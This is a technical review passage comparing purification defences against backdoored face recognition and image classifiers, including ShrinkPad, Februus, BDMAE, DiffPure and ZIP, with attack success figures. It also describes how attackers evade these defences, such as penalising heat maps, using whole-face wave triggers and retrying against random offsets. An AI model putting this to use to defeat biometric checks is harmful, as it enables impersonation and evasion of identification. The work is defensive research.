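When ShrinkPad is applied after alignment, no later step reverses it. It displaces the trigger as it did on CIFAR-10, but it also moves the face off the template, with the risks described above. Aligning the face again would restore the positions of both the trigger and the face.

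ShrinkPad may also move the trigger too little. In one of their attacks on feature extractors, Le Roux and colleagues put a 15×15 patch in the bottom right corner of the face. ShrinkPad-14 moves this patch by at most 0.93 of its width along each axis, while ShrinkPad-4 moves the 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10 by up to 1.33 widths. To move the face patch by up to 1.33 widths, the defender would need p = 20, which leaves the eyes 29 pixels apart.

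The training procedure may make such a patch even harder to disable. Le Roux and colleagues assume an attacker who stamps triggers on raw images, and they randomly crop and mirror the images during training. The patch may therefore appear at several positions and in both lower corners. Li and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 how well a backdoor survives ShrinkPad when its trigger varies during training. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varies the trigger much more, by using a generative model to place an object, such as a red flower, differently in each picture. The attack is designed to survive visual distortions and to work for face verification as well as classification.

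There appears to be no published test of ShrinkPad on a backdoored embedding model trained on aligned faces. The nearest is *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that includes random resizing and padding among its defences for face verification. Adversarial training, which changes the model, was the most robust defence in the benchmark, though it lowered accuracy on normal images. *RobFR* covers adversarial examples, where an attacker computes a small disturbance to fool a model that has no backdoor. That disturbance depends on the attacked image and model, whereas a backdoored network has trained on its trigger many times, so results on resizing adversarial images would be weak evidence about a planted trigger.

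### Backdoors in complete face recognition systems

It matters whether a purifier runs before or after the aligner, partly because an attacker can choose which model to corrupt. Le Roux and colleagues assumed that the attacker corrupts one model through its supply chain, usually by poisoning its training data, and then impersonates an accomplice who enrolled with the trigger. They combined two face detectors, two antispoofing models and five feature extractors into 20 systems, and tested 15 attack scenarios.

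The attacks do different things to different models:

- A face generation attack makes the detector report a face wherever the trigger appears.
- A landmark shift attack makes the detector report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees, so the aligner produces a crooked crop.
- An attack on the antispoofing model makes a photograph or screen count as a live face.
- An All-to-One attack makes the extractor give everyone who wears the trigger nearly the same embedding.
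- A Master Face attack tries to make one triggered face match many people who enrolled normally.

They also tested a wearable adversarial mask that fools an extractor with no backdoor.

To measure an attack on the whole system, they multiply the rates at which triggered faces get through its stages:

survival rate = detection precision × antispoofing pass rate × false match rate

The false match rate is the extractor's ASR on pairs of triggered faces that passed the earlier stages. The table gives results in per cent for a system with a MobileNetV1 detector, an AENet antispoofing model and a MobileFaceNet extractor. The wave is a faint sine pattern over the whole face.

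| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Passed antispoofing | Falsely matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, landmark shift | blue square | 99.5 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| Detector, landmark shift | wave | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Antispoofing model | patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Antispoofing model | wave | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Extractor, All-to-One | patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
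| Extractor, All-to-One | wave | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |

The patch almost always works on the extractor when a face carrying it gets that far, but the antispoofing model rejects about four in five of those faces. The wave does much better and does not need a backdoor in the extractor. In the fourth row, a clean extractor matched 89.6% of the pairs of different people when both wore the wave. The pattern evidently makes faces look alike to the extractor, so most of the wave's success in the last row may not come from the extractor's backdoor. This makes ShrinkPad less likely to work against the wave, because a wave that has moved and shrunk slightly still covers both faces.

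ShrinkPad also seems unlikely to stop the detector attacks, although here it could process the camera image before it reaches the corrupted model. In the landmark shift attack, the blue square's width is always a tenth of the shorter side of the face's box. If ShrinkPad shrinks the face, the square shrinks with it and stays the same size relative to the face as in training. In the face generation attack, the training images contain triggers at random positions, so moving the trigger should matter little. Both points are inferences from how Le Roux and colleagues built the triggers, as they did not test input purification.

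They had more trouble with Master Face attacks, which never exceeded a 15.2% success rate on the extractors alone. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a similar "master key" attack by Guo and colleagues that succeeded more than 90% of the time. But Guo and colleagues controlled the whole training process and attacked a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and directly outputs whether they show the same person. Such a network can learn to output a match whenever one particular face appears. The attack is much harder on an extractor, which has to produce a single embedding close to those of many different people.

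In the study's physical test with a beige sticky note, the attack had a survival rate of about 70% when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The test involved only ten people, so the percentages are rough.

Their own defence, Early Identity Pruning, works during training. Extractors usually learn by classifying the people in the training set, and they tend to learn the identity that carries the trigger sooner than the others, because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than a face. Starting at batch 500, the defence removes all images of the identity that the network recognises best, and repeats this every 500 batches until ten identities are gone. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, but this is clearly a slip, given the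 text.) On all five extractors, attack success fell to zero by batch 3,000, and the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones.

Removing nine innocent people from a training set of many thousands is a small loss. But the defence requires control of training, so someone who downloads a finished extractor can't use it. Le Roux and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of images per identity. Their backdoor still worked when one training image in 2,000 carried the trigger, but failed at one in 10,000.

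### A threshold in place of a list

If a defender applies ShrinkPad to aligned faces, a legitimate user's similarity score must still reach the threshold τ for a verification system to recognise them. A classifier that chooses among 170 people only has to rank that user above the other 169.

At a FAR of 0.01%, one stranger in 10,000 reaches τ. The chance that the best of 169 strangers does so is

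1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁹ ≈ 1.7%

In the other 98% of cases, the right person can score below τ and still beat everyone else on the list. At a FAR of 0.1%, the figure is 84%. The calculation is only approximate, because it treats strangers' scores as independent and a classifier's scores as if they were similarities between embeddings, but it shows how much further the right person's score can fall before a classifier makes a mistake.

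Yang and colleagues give thresholds for real models, chosen for the best accuracy on LFW and stated as squared distances between embeddings of length 1. A squared distance D corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − D/2, so the public ArcFace model's threshold of 1.432 is a similarity of 0.284, and FaceNet's 1.159 is 0.42. In an invented example, a user scores 0.35 on the ArcFace model and the best of 169 strangers scores 0.20. If purification lowers the user's score to 0.27, a classifier still names the right person, but the verification system rejects them.

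The operator could lower the threshold to let such users back in, but the system would then accept more strangers, and the change can only help so much. Accuracy on LFW is normally measured by fitting a threshold on nine tenths of the pairs and testing it on the rest, so the thresholds in Kim, Yun and Ro's tests were presumably already adjusted for the misaligned faces. ArcFace's accuracy on the random boxes was still only 64%.

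Misalignment can also cause false matches. In the landmark shift attack with the blue square, an extractor with no backdoor matched 83.3% of pairs of different people. The same extractor matched only 2.9% when a patch was pasted onto normally aligned faces. The patches are not identical, but the crooked crops are probably the main reason for the difference. ShrinkPad doesn't rotate faces, but it gives every crop a black border, so a defender would need to check that this shared border doesn't raise the FAR, as well as measuring how many legitimate users the system rejects.

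### Purifying enrolled photographs

So far, the purifier has changed only the new photograph, so the system compares a displaced face with an embedding of an aligned one. Purifying the enrolled photographs too does not remove this mismatch if the random offsets are independent, because the two faces can move in opposite directions.

Kim, Yun and Ro found that ArcFace scored 79.0% on whole LFW photographs without face detection, but 64.1% with random boxes. They attribute the lower score mainly to mismatches between the two photographs in a pair. If so, using one fixed offset for all photographs should reject fewer legitimate users. But a fixed offset removes the defence's randomness, and an attacker who learns the offset can place the trigger to compensate.

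The system that Le Roux and colleagues describe stores embeddings, so everyone would have to enrol again unless the operator has also kept the photographs.

In principle, a defender can stop the All-to-One attack without purifying the enrolled photographs. The backdoor maps people wearing the trigger to one region of the embedding space, and the accomplice's stored embedding lies in that region. If the purifier disables the trigger in the attacker's new photograph, the extractor produces an embedding of the attacker's own face, or of a somewhat damaged version of it. That embedding should be far from the region, so the system correctly rejects the match.

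This standard is easier to meet than backdoored accuracy is for a purifier on a classifier, because the purifier does not need to recover the attacker's true identity. The attacker claims to be someone else, so the system only has to reject the claim. A purifier that destroyed every face would also block the attack, but it would lock out every user. The false rejection rate for legitimate users therefore determines whether a purifier is usable.

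People try again when a system rejects them, and with random offsets each retry can give a different result. A single-image test does not capture this. If the trigger still works at 2% of the offsets, an attacker with 20 attempts, each with a fresh offset, has a 33% chance of getting in. Retries also help legitimate users, so the operator has to weigh both effects when setting the number of attempts.

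Yang and colleagues distinguish impersonation from dodging, in which someone tries to avoid being recognized as themselves. If a system searches for people on a watchlist, a purifier has to defend against both. Suppose a wanted person wears a trigger that makes them match a harmless accomplice. A purifier that only breaks this match leaves them unidentified. To identify them, the system needs the purifier to preserve enough of the face, in the right place and at the right size, to match it with the correct record.

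## Finding the patch and repainting it

A purifier that repaints only the suspected trigger region of a face leaves the rest at its original position and size, so it avoids the misalignment that ShrinkPad causes. But it has to find the trigger first, and it should ideally repaint nothing on a clean face.

### Februus and its heat map

A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so a backdoored model's decision should depend heavily on one small region. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) presents a purifier that finds this region with GradCAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image contributed most to a network's prediction.

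Let y be the network's score for the class it predicts, and aᵢ the feature maps (coarse grids of activations) in its last convolutional layer. GradCAM averages the gradient of y over all positions in each map to get a weight αᵢ, then computes a heat map:

H = ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Februus rescales H to the range 0 to 1 and covers the region above a chosen threshold with a grey box. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on unlabelled images with random holes in them, then fills the gap. Without this filling step, accuracy drops by up to 10%.

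GradCAM needs the model's weights and gradients, so someone who rents a model through a cloud service can't use Februus.

Doan and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-16 classifier for 170 people from VGGFace2, with a flag on the person's shirt or a tattoo on the face as the trigger. ASR fell from 100% to zero, while CA fell only from 91.86% to 91.79%. A trigger in several pieces had an ASR of only 0.3% after purification. The method worked less well against a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on 50 of the 170 people, reducing its ASR from 98.0% to 15.2%.

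Large triggers make repainting harder because the GAN has to generate whatever the trigger covered. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, ASR fell to 1.9%, but accuracy was only 80.6%.

An attacker who knows about Februus can train the backdoored model to keep its heat map away from the trigger. Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian traffic signs. A weak penalty on the heat map made little difference to the defence. A strong penalty lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, and it reduced the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a user would probably notice.

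### Clean faces under a heat map

Because Februus rescales every heat map to a maximum of 1, some region will exceed the threshold even if the image has no trigger. On a clean face, that region is likely to contain the features that identify the person. The GAN then replaces them with plausible features that may not look like the person's own.

Sun and colleagues retested Februus on VGGFace2 with a ResNet-50 and small icons as triggers, replacing GradCAM with each of two newer variants in turn. Accuracy on clean faces (CA) fell from 95.5% to 65.5% with one variant and 63.1% with the other, but accuracy on triggered faces (BA) was about 89% with both. One would expect this difference if the heat map highlights the icon when there is one and the face when there isn't.

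The two studies report very different losses of accuracy on clean faces. The choice of network explains only part of the difference, since CA still fell by about ten points when Sun and colleagues tried a VGG-16. Doan and colleagues used held-out images to set a threshold that would keep the loss of accuracy below two points. Sun and colleagues tried three thresholds and reported the one with the best combined CA and BA, which can lower CA in order to remove more triggers. The heat-map variants and the triggers also differed. The original result may well be sound for the model it was tuned on, but it doesn't seem to hold for others.

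The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10. With a single coloured pixel as the trigger and GradCAM++ as the heat map, a threshold of 0.6 gave a CA of 74.7% and a BA of 91.2%. A threshold of 0.8 raised CA to 90.8% but lowered BA to 66.0%.

### Covering the patch with masks

Another way to find a patch is to cover parts of the image and see whether the model's prediction changes. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for adversarial patches, which fool a model that has no backdoor, and it needs only the model's predictions. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum mask width as p + s − 1 pixels for a patch p pixels wide and masks spaced s pixels apart. A 3-pixel patch with a spacing of 4 therefore needs masks at least 6 pixels wide.

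The procedure has two rounds:

1. Classify one copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If a copy disagrees with the majority, add a second mask to it in every position. If the label never changes, the first mask has probably covered the patch, so return this copy's label.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

The test in step 2 relies on the model recognising an image with two pieces missing. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that PatchCleanser therefore fine-tunes the model on images with pieces cut out. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranks PatchCleanser as the best provable defence against patches for single-label classifiers.

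Sun and colleagues applied it to backdoored models that the defender can't fine-tune. On VGGFace2, CA was 93.0%, but BA was only 43.0% and ASR was 56.9%. They found that the second mask often produced a third label, neither the true one nor the attacker's. The copy then failed the test in step 2, and the majority label from the first round was the attacker's target.

They also made a variant that uses a different vote to settle inconsistent cases. It reached a BA of 94.7% and an ASR of zero on faces, but CA fell to 50.7%, presumably because a single mask over an important part of a clean face can now change the answer. CA also fell to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. It was even lower on traffic signs, between 11% and 15% with three of the triggers, perhaps because a mask can easily hide the digits on a speed-limit sign.

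### BDMAE step by step

Sun and colleagues' method, Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder (BDMAE), also needs only the model's predicted labels. It uses a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. The MAE is a public model trained on ImageNet, used in two sizes, Base and Large. It divides an image into a 14×14 grid of square tokens. At 224×224 pixels, each token is 16 pixels wide, slightly larger than the 15×15 icons used as triggers on faces.

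1. Record the model's label ŷ for the test image x. Enlarge a small image to 224×224 whenever the MAE has to process it.
2. Hide a random 75% of the tokens (147 of 196), let the MAE fill them in, and record the model's label for the result. Do this with five masks in each of five rounds, which gives 25 restored images.
3. Give each token an image score, which is high where the restorations look unlike the original.
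4. Give each token a label score, which is high if the token was often hidden when the label changed.
5. Refine both scores in ten further tests, then average them.
6. Let the MAE repaint the tokens that score at least 0.6, then repeat with thresholds of 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4.
7. Fuse the five results into one image and classify it.

The scores in steps 3 and 4 are

S_image = (1/5) Σₒ [1 − SSIM(x, x̃ₒ)]

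S_label = (1/25) Σₒ,ⱼ mₒ,ⱼ · 1[ŷₒ,ⱼ ≠ ŷ]

Here o counts the rounds and j the masks within a round. The image x̃ₒ combines only the repainted parts of the five restorations from round o, so no original trigger pixels remain. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of two images and equals 1 where they are identical. The value mₒ,ⱼ is 1 if the mask hid the token and 0 otherwise. The last factor is 1 if the label ŷₒ,ⱼ of the restored image differs from ŷ and 0 otherwise.

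Suppose a trigger fits inside one token, and the model gives the attacker's label whenever that token is visible and the true label otherwise. The 25 masks hide the token about 19 times, and the label changes each time, so its label score is 19/25 = 0.76. An ordinary token is hidden in about 14 of those 19 images, so its label score is 14/25 = 0.56. If the SSIM is 0.1 at the trigger and 0.8 at the ordinary token, their image scores are 0.9 and 0.2. The averages are then 0.83 and 0.38, and only the trigger is above the lowest threshold. But an ordinary token with a slightly lower SSIM of 0.7 would average 0.43, and the MAE would repaint it too.

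BDMAE then refines the scores to widen the gap between trigger and ordinary tokens. In each test, it hides half of the highest-scoring tokens, choosing them partly at random but favoring those that score highly or touch one already chosen. If the label changes, the hidden half gains 0.05 and the other half loses 0.05. If the label stays the same, the adjustments are reversed. In the example, the trigger token gains 0.05 in every test, whichever half it is in, or 0.5 over ten tests. An ordinary token sometimes gains and sometimes loses, so its changes partly cancel out.

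BDMAE uses five thresholds, which makes it less sensitive to the exact score. If a token's final score is 0.52, for example, the MAE repaints it at thresholds of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, and the final image averages those three versions. Tokens below every threshold keep their original pixels. If more than a quarter of the tokens exceed the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds until no more than a quarter do. This limits the damage when scores are high across a clean image.

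The whole process takes about 47 predictions per test image: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for refining the two scores and one for the result. *BDFirewall* criticises this reliance on predictions as expensive, and the expense would matter to a customer who pays for each prediction.

### Small icons on faces and photographs

BDMAE works well on the face classifier. With a ResNet-50, the Base version reduced ASR from 100% to 1.6% and CA from 95.5% to 91.3%, and BA was 92.0%. The table gives average percentages over several small patch triggers for each image set.

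| Image set | CA, no defence | CA, Base | BA, Base | CA, Large | BA, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet100 | 82.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Faces lose more clean accuracy than CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs, but ImageNet photographs of the same size lose much more. With the Base version, clean accuracy falls by 22.3 points on ImageNet50 and 4.2 points on faces, even though the MAE was trained on ImageNet and not specifically on faces, which should have favoured the photographs. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that purification works on simple images and fails on faces.

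The backdoor does not cause the drop in CA on ImageNet50. When Sun and colleagues ran BDMAE on a model without a backdoor, CA fell by almost the same amount, from 84.2% to 61.8%. BA is also higher than CA on ImageNet50, as it was with Februus on faces, because the purifier repaints content that the model needs when an image has no trigger.

Part of the loss comes from image size. Sun and colleagues explain that SSIM compares windows about five pixels wide, which cover whole features of a CIFAR-10 image but only fine detail in a 224×224 one. The MAE rarely reproduces this detail exactly, so clean regions get high image scores. On ImageNet50, the Large version did better with the label score alone, which gave a CA of about 76%. But image size can't explain why faces do so much better than photographs. The choice of classes may matter, since the ImageNet subsets take the first classes in alphabetical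 order. If this means the order of ImageNet's identifiers, the first 50 are mostly fish, birds and reptiles, some of which differ only in small markings.

The result on faces has limits of its own:

- The model is a classifier, so nobody had to reach a similarity threshold. Sun and colleagues did not test an embedding model.
- The triggers were five small icons, and repainting such a small area invents very little of a face.
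- The loss varies with the network. With the Base version, CA fell by 6.1 points on a ResNet-18 and by 7.8 on a VGG-16.
- Sun and colleagues describe resizing the photographs but no alignment step, although alignment should matter less to a purifier that leaves the face where it is.

Using BDMAE in a verification system would require changing its label score, because an embedding model doesn't output labels. The score could use the system's decision to accept or reject instead. Hiding the trigger would then make the system reject an attacker it had accepted, which is the change the method needs. But hiding three quarters of a legitimate user's face might also cause a rejection, which would give clean parts of the face high scores.

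The other option is to drop the label score. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) did this to adapt BDMAE to models that answer questions about images. On faces, dropping it would probably make the defense much weaker. When Sun and colleagues used only the image score with the Large version, ASR ranged from 4.8% to 44.1% across the five icons.

### Triggers in several pieces

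BDMAE relies on the trigger being local. The MAE fills hidden tokens from the visible ones, so it can remove a trigger only if a mask hides all of it, or enough to disable it. When a pattern covers the whole image, every visible token carries part of it, and the MAE may reproduce it in the hidden ones. If it does, the label stays the same and the label score is zero everywhere. Before refinement, a token would then need an image score of at least 0.8 to reach the lowest threshold, which is unlikely if the restoration closely resembles the triggered original.

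Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BDMAE focuses on local triggers. They suggest transforming the image first if a trigger covers all of it, but leave this for future work. *SemPurify* measured an average ASR of 40.3% for BDMAE on CIFAR-10 across a mix of attacks that included blended and warping triggers.

A trigger can also be local but scattered, as in the four-corner attack, which puts a 3×3 checkerboard in each corner of the image. If each corner took up one token, a random mask would hide all four only about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), compared with 75% for a single patch. BDMAE still kept both CA and BA between 93% and 95% on traffic signs. Its search favours neighbouring tokens but is evidently random enough to reach all four corners.

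Input-aware triggers are harder to remove. Each image gets its own trigger, made of irregular coloured curves or shapes, often broken into fragments. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE-Base cut ASR from 98.4% to 10.5%, with a BA of 81.8%, about nine points lower than for simple patches. ShrinkPad did about as well when it shrank the images by a quarter in width and height, with an ASR of 7.1% and a BA of 80.6%. On traffic signs, BDMAE left an ASR of 21.4% with Base and 27.4% with Large. Februus did worse on CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 35.9% or 68.1%, depending on the heat map. On traffic signs it left 12.2% or 24.8%, so BDMAE had no clear advantage in ASR there. Sun and colleagues did not test either scattered trigger on faces.

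### Later methods

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) replaces the fixed grid with regions that follow the outlines in the image. Its method, TRIM, divides the image with a general-purpose segmentation model, repaints one region at a time and checks whether the label changes. It then combines all the regions that changed the label and repaints them together in the original image.

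Repainting a region may change the label simply because the region contained real content, so TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background. This makes sense for a photograph of a ship, but it would protect a face less well, because the segmentation model might treat an eye or a mouth as a separate small region. If repainting that region changed the predicted identity, TRIM would flag it as a trigger.

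On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8% and CA from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-10, ASR fell to 5.1% and CA from 81.6% to 76.8%. These averages include "blended" triggers, but those triggers were 3×3 pixels, so the averages are weak evidence of how TRIM handles patterns that cover the whole image. Input-aware triggers were again the hardest, with an ASR of 16.3%. Two triggers in one image can in principle defeat the search, because if either is enough to activate the backdoor, repainting one leaves the label unchanged. In the test with two triggers, ASR still fell to 3.5%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test faces.

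*From Detection to Correction* (2025), a defence for face recognition, uses vision-language models to detect a trigger and then adds noise to neutralise it. Detecting the trigger first could spare clean faces, because the system can leave an image unchanged if it finds no trigger. But a trigger that the detector misses reaches the model intact. *SemPurify* observed this trade-off in another purifier, which preserved clean images better but left a higher attack success rate in several tests.

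## Regenerating the whole image with a diffusion model

BDMAE fails against a trigger that covers the whole image, because there is no clean part left to restore the image from. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images) to generate a clean version, without looking for the trigger. This may remove the trigger, but it also regenerates content that didn't need fixing, including the details that identify a face.

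### How DiffPure works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, called DiffPure, as a defense against adversarial perturbations, which are faint patterns that can fool a model even if it has no backdoor. The defender chooses a time t* between 0 and 1, which sets how much noise to add to the image.

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε:

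x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0 and classify the result:

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]dt + √β(t) · dw

In the first formula, α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(u)du), where β is the rate at which noise enters. α falls from 1, when the image is untouched, to almost 0, when only noise remains. In the second, s is the network's estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more probable, and dw is a little fresh noise. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative. Two runs on the same photograph give different results because both steps add random noise.

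The diffusion model is trained independently of the classifier and the attack, so DiffPure works with a rented classifier and doesn't require the defender to supply clean images.

The result depends on t*. The table below uses a common schedule, in which β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20, and pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The last two columns give the strength of a faint pattern and of a patch after step 1, each divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The faint pattern changes each pixel by 16 of 255 brightness levels, the limit in one of Nie and colleagues' examples, and the patch is white on black.

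| t* | Share of image kept, √α | Noise, √(1 − α) | Faint pattern ÷ noise | Patch ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

At t* = 0.3, the setting in that example, the faint pattern is a tenth as strong as the noise, but the patch still stands out. The noise doesn't hide the patch as well as it hid the faint pattern at t* = 0.1 until t* reaches about 0.6. Even then, a denoiser can average neighbouring pixels. Over a 15×15 patch, this makes the noise 15 times smaller, so the patch is still about five times as strong as the remaining noise. A faint line beside the mouth, with a tenth of the patch's contrast, is already well below the noise at t* = 0.3, so any line the model restores there is a guess.

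Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise is added. The proof doesn't require the attack to be faint, so it covers visible patches too, but it gives no guarantee that a tolerable amount of noise will be enough. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

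Here x is the clean image, εₐ is the adversarial perturbation and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. C_s comes from an assumed limit on the network's output, and C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and the confidence level required of the bound. The last two terms grow with t*, reflecting the harm done by adding noise. But the bound can't be used to choose t*, because it is tightest at t* = 0, where no purification happens, and under the schedule above its second term at t* = 0.3 is at least 87% of the largest possible distance between two images.

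### DiffPure against planted triggers

Sun and colleagues compared DiffPure with BDMAE on backdoored models, using a public diffusion model from OpenAI that generates 256×256 images. Because sampling is slow, they tested only 500 images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was about 16% after DiffPure, with either of two sampling methods, and about 1% after BDMAE. DiffPure's clean accuracy was also low. They suggest that the reverse process changes the image's content, and give VGGFace2 as an example because recognising a face depends heavily on fine detail.

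The pictures of purified faces show changed expressions and facial features. On traffic signs, DiffPure sometimes failed to recover the digits. The trigger was still visible in some images, although it didn't always activate the backdoor.

Enlarging small images to fit the diffusion model may have made this worse. A CIFAR-10 image is enlarged eightfold in each direction, so a 3×3 trigger becomes a 24×24 block, and noise hides a large block less well than a small one. Sun and colleagues found that the restored content differed more from the original in low-resolution images.

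The diffusion model and BDMAE's masked autoencoder both learned from ImageNet photographs and not specifically from faces, but BDMAE lost only about four points of CA on the same face classifier. The training data alone therefore probably does not explain the altered features. BDMAE keeps the original pixels over most of the face, so its weaknesses as a generator of faces matter much less.

### ZIP: keeping the blurred image fixed

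A defender can constrain the diffusion model by requiring its output to agree with a coarse version of the input. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces ZIP, which blurs the image to damage the trigger, then generates a sharp image that would match the blurred input if blurred the same way.

Let A be average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its average, and let A† copy each average back to every pixel in its block. Any image x then splits into the part that the blur keeps and the part that it removes:

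x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

I is the operation that leaves an image unchanged. If the triggered image is x + p, the blurred version available to the defender is xᴬ = A(x + p). An ideal purified image x₀ would satisfy

x₀ = A†xᴬ − A†Ap + (I − A†A)x₀

The middle term subtracts the blurred trigger. But the defender doesn't know p, so ZIP leaves this term out. Starting from pure noise, it applies the following correction to the noisy image xₜ at each step:

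x̂ₜ = √ᾱₜ · A†xᴬ + (I − A†A)xₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · A†Aεₜ

Here εₜ is the network's estimate of the noise, and ᾱₜ has the same role as α in DiffPure. The first term determines the coarse content, the second adds detail from the diffusion model, and the third gives the coarse part the right amount of noise for that step.

Take a block of four pixels with values 90, 110, 80 and 120. Their average is 100. ZIP keeps the average and generates new differences from it, so the block might come back as 105, 95, 110 and 90. Now consider three triggers:

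- A trigger that adds 100 to one pixel raises the average by 25. ZIP spreads that extra brightness over the block.
- A tiny checkerboard that adds 50 to two pixels and subtracts 50 from the other two doesn't change the average. The blur removes it completely.
- A white square that fills the block has a white average, so all four pixels come back white.

Shi and colleagues show that the final image is the sum of the ideal image, the blurred trigger A†Ap, and an error that blurring would remove. They argue that A†Ap is usually negligible because most triggers are faint or consist of fine texture. This argument is reasonable for noise, but much less so for a solid patch wider than the blocks.

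In practice ZIP relaxes the constraint as it goes. It mixes the corrected image x̂ₜ with the diffusion model's own xₜ:

x̃ₜ = (1 − ᾱₜ^λ) · x̂ₜ + ᾱₜ^λ · xₜ

With λ = 1, the corrected image has 90% of the weight when ᾱₜ is 0.1 and only 10% when ᾱₜ reaches 0.9. Near the end of sampling, the diffusion model can therefore remove some of the leftover trigger, but it can also drift from the original content.

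ZIP requires no training and no clean images. To save time, Shi and colleagues use a sampler with fewer steps and suggest tiling small images, which would fit 64 CIFAR-10 images into one 256×256 picture.

### ZIP's original results

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of 256×256 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. PhysicalBA is Li and colleagues' hardened attack, whose trigger varies during training. Each table cell shows CA / ASR / BA in per cent.

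| Images and attack | No defence | Blur alone | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 82.3 / 100 / 10.0 | 58.2 / 21.8 / 53.5 | 79.0 / 5.5 / 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 80.3 / 100 / 10.0 | 55.9 / 3.0 / 49.9 | 72.6 / 7.8 / 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA | 85.3 / 98.7 / 11.2 | 41.8 / 1.1 / 41.4 | 80.1 / 4.3 / 80.3 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.5 / 100 / 5.7 | 96.0 / 7.3 / 95.1 | 96.2 / 6.2 / 96.0 |
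| GTSRB, Blended | 96.6 / 99.9 / 5.8 | 93.7 / 11.1 / 73.9 | 95.7 / 8.5 / 81.3 |
| GTSRB, PhysicalBA | 96.8 / 100 / 5.7 | 91.0 / 5.5 / 90.5 | 95.4 / 6.6 / 94.9 |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 85.0 / 94.5 / 15.0 | 81.5 / 16.5 / 79.9 | 84.1 / 7.6 / 84.0 |
| Imagenette, Blended | 86.1 / 99.9 / 10.2 | 79.0 / 79.4 / 25.6 | 81.4 / 8.4 / 78.4 |
| Imagenette, PhysicalBA | 90.7 / 72.9 / 34.3 | 84.8 / 32.4 / 74.9 | 87.3 / 10.9 / 86.5 |

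On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the generated detail recovers about 21 of the 24 points of CA lost to blurring. BA is close to CA in every test with BadNets or PhysicalBA, but for Blended it is about 15 points below CA on both sets of 32×32 images. The blended trigger evidently still causes mistakes on those images, even though the attacker rarely gets the target label.

Some of the remaining ASR may come from test images that really belong to the target class. On GTSRB, the undefended model's BA suggests that these make up 5.7% of the test images, so ZIP's ASR of 6.2% against BadNets may be close to that of a perfect defense.

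Shi and colleagues report Imagenette results for each blur block size, and the figures in their main comparison match 2×2 blocks for BadNets but 4×4 blocks for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the block size to suit the attack. With 2×2 blocks, ZIP leaves an ASR of 26.1% for Blended and 22.9% for PhysicalBA. Using 4×4 blocks for all three attacks would have worsened the results only slightly, lowering CA for BadNets to 82.8%.

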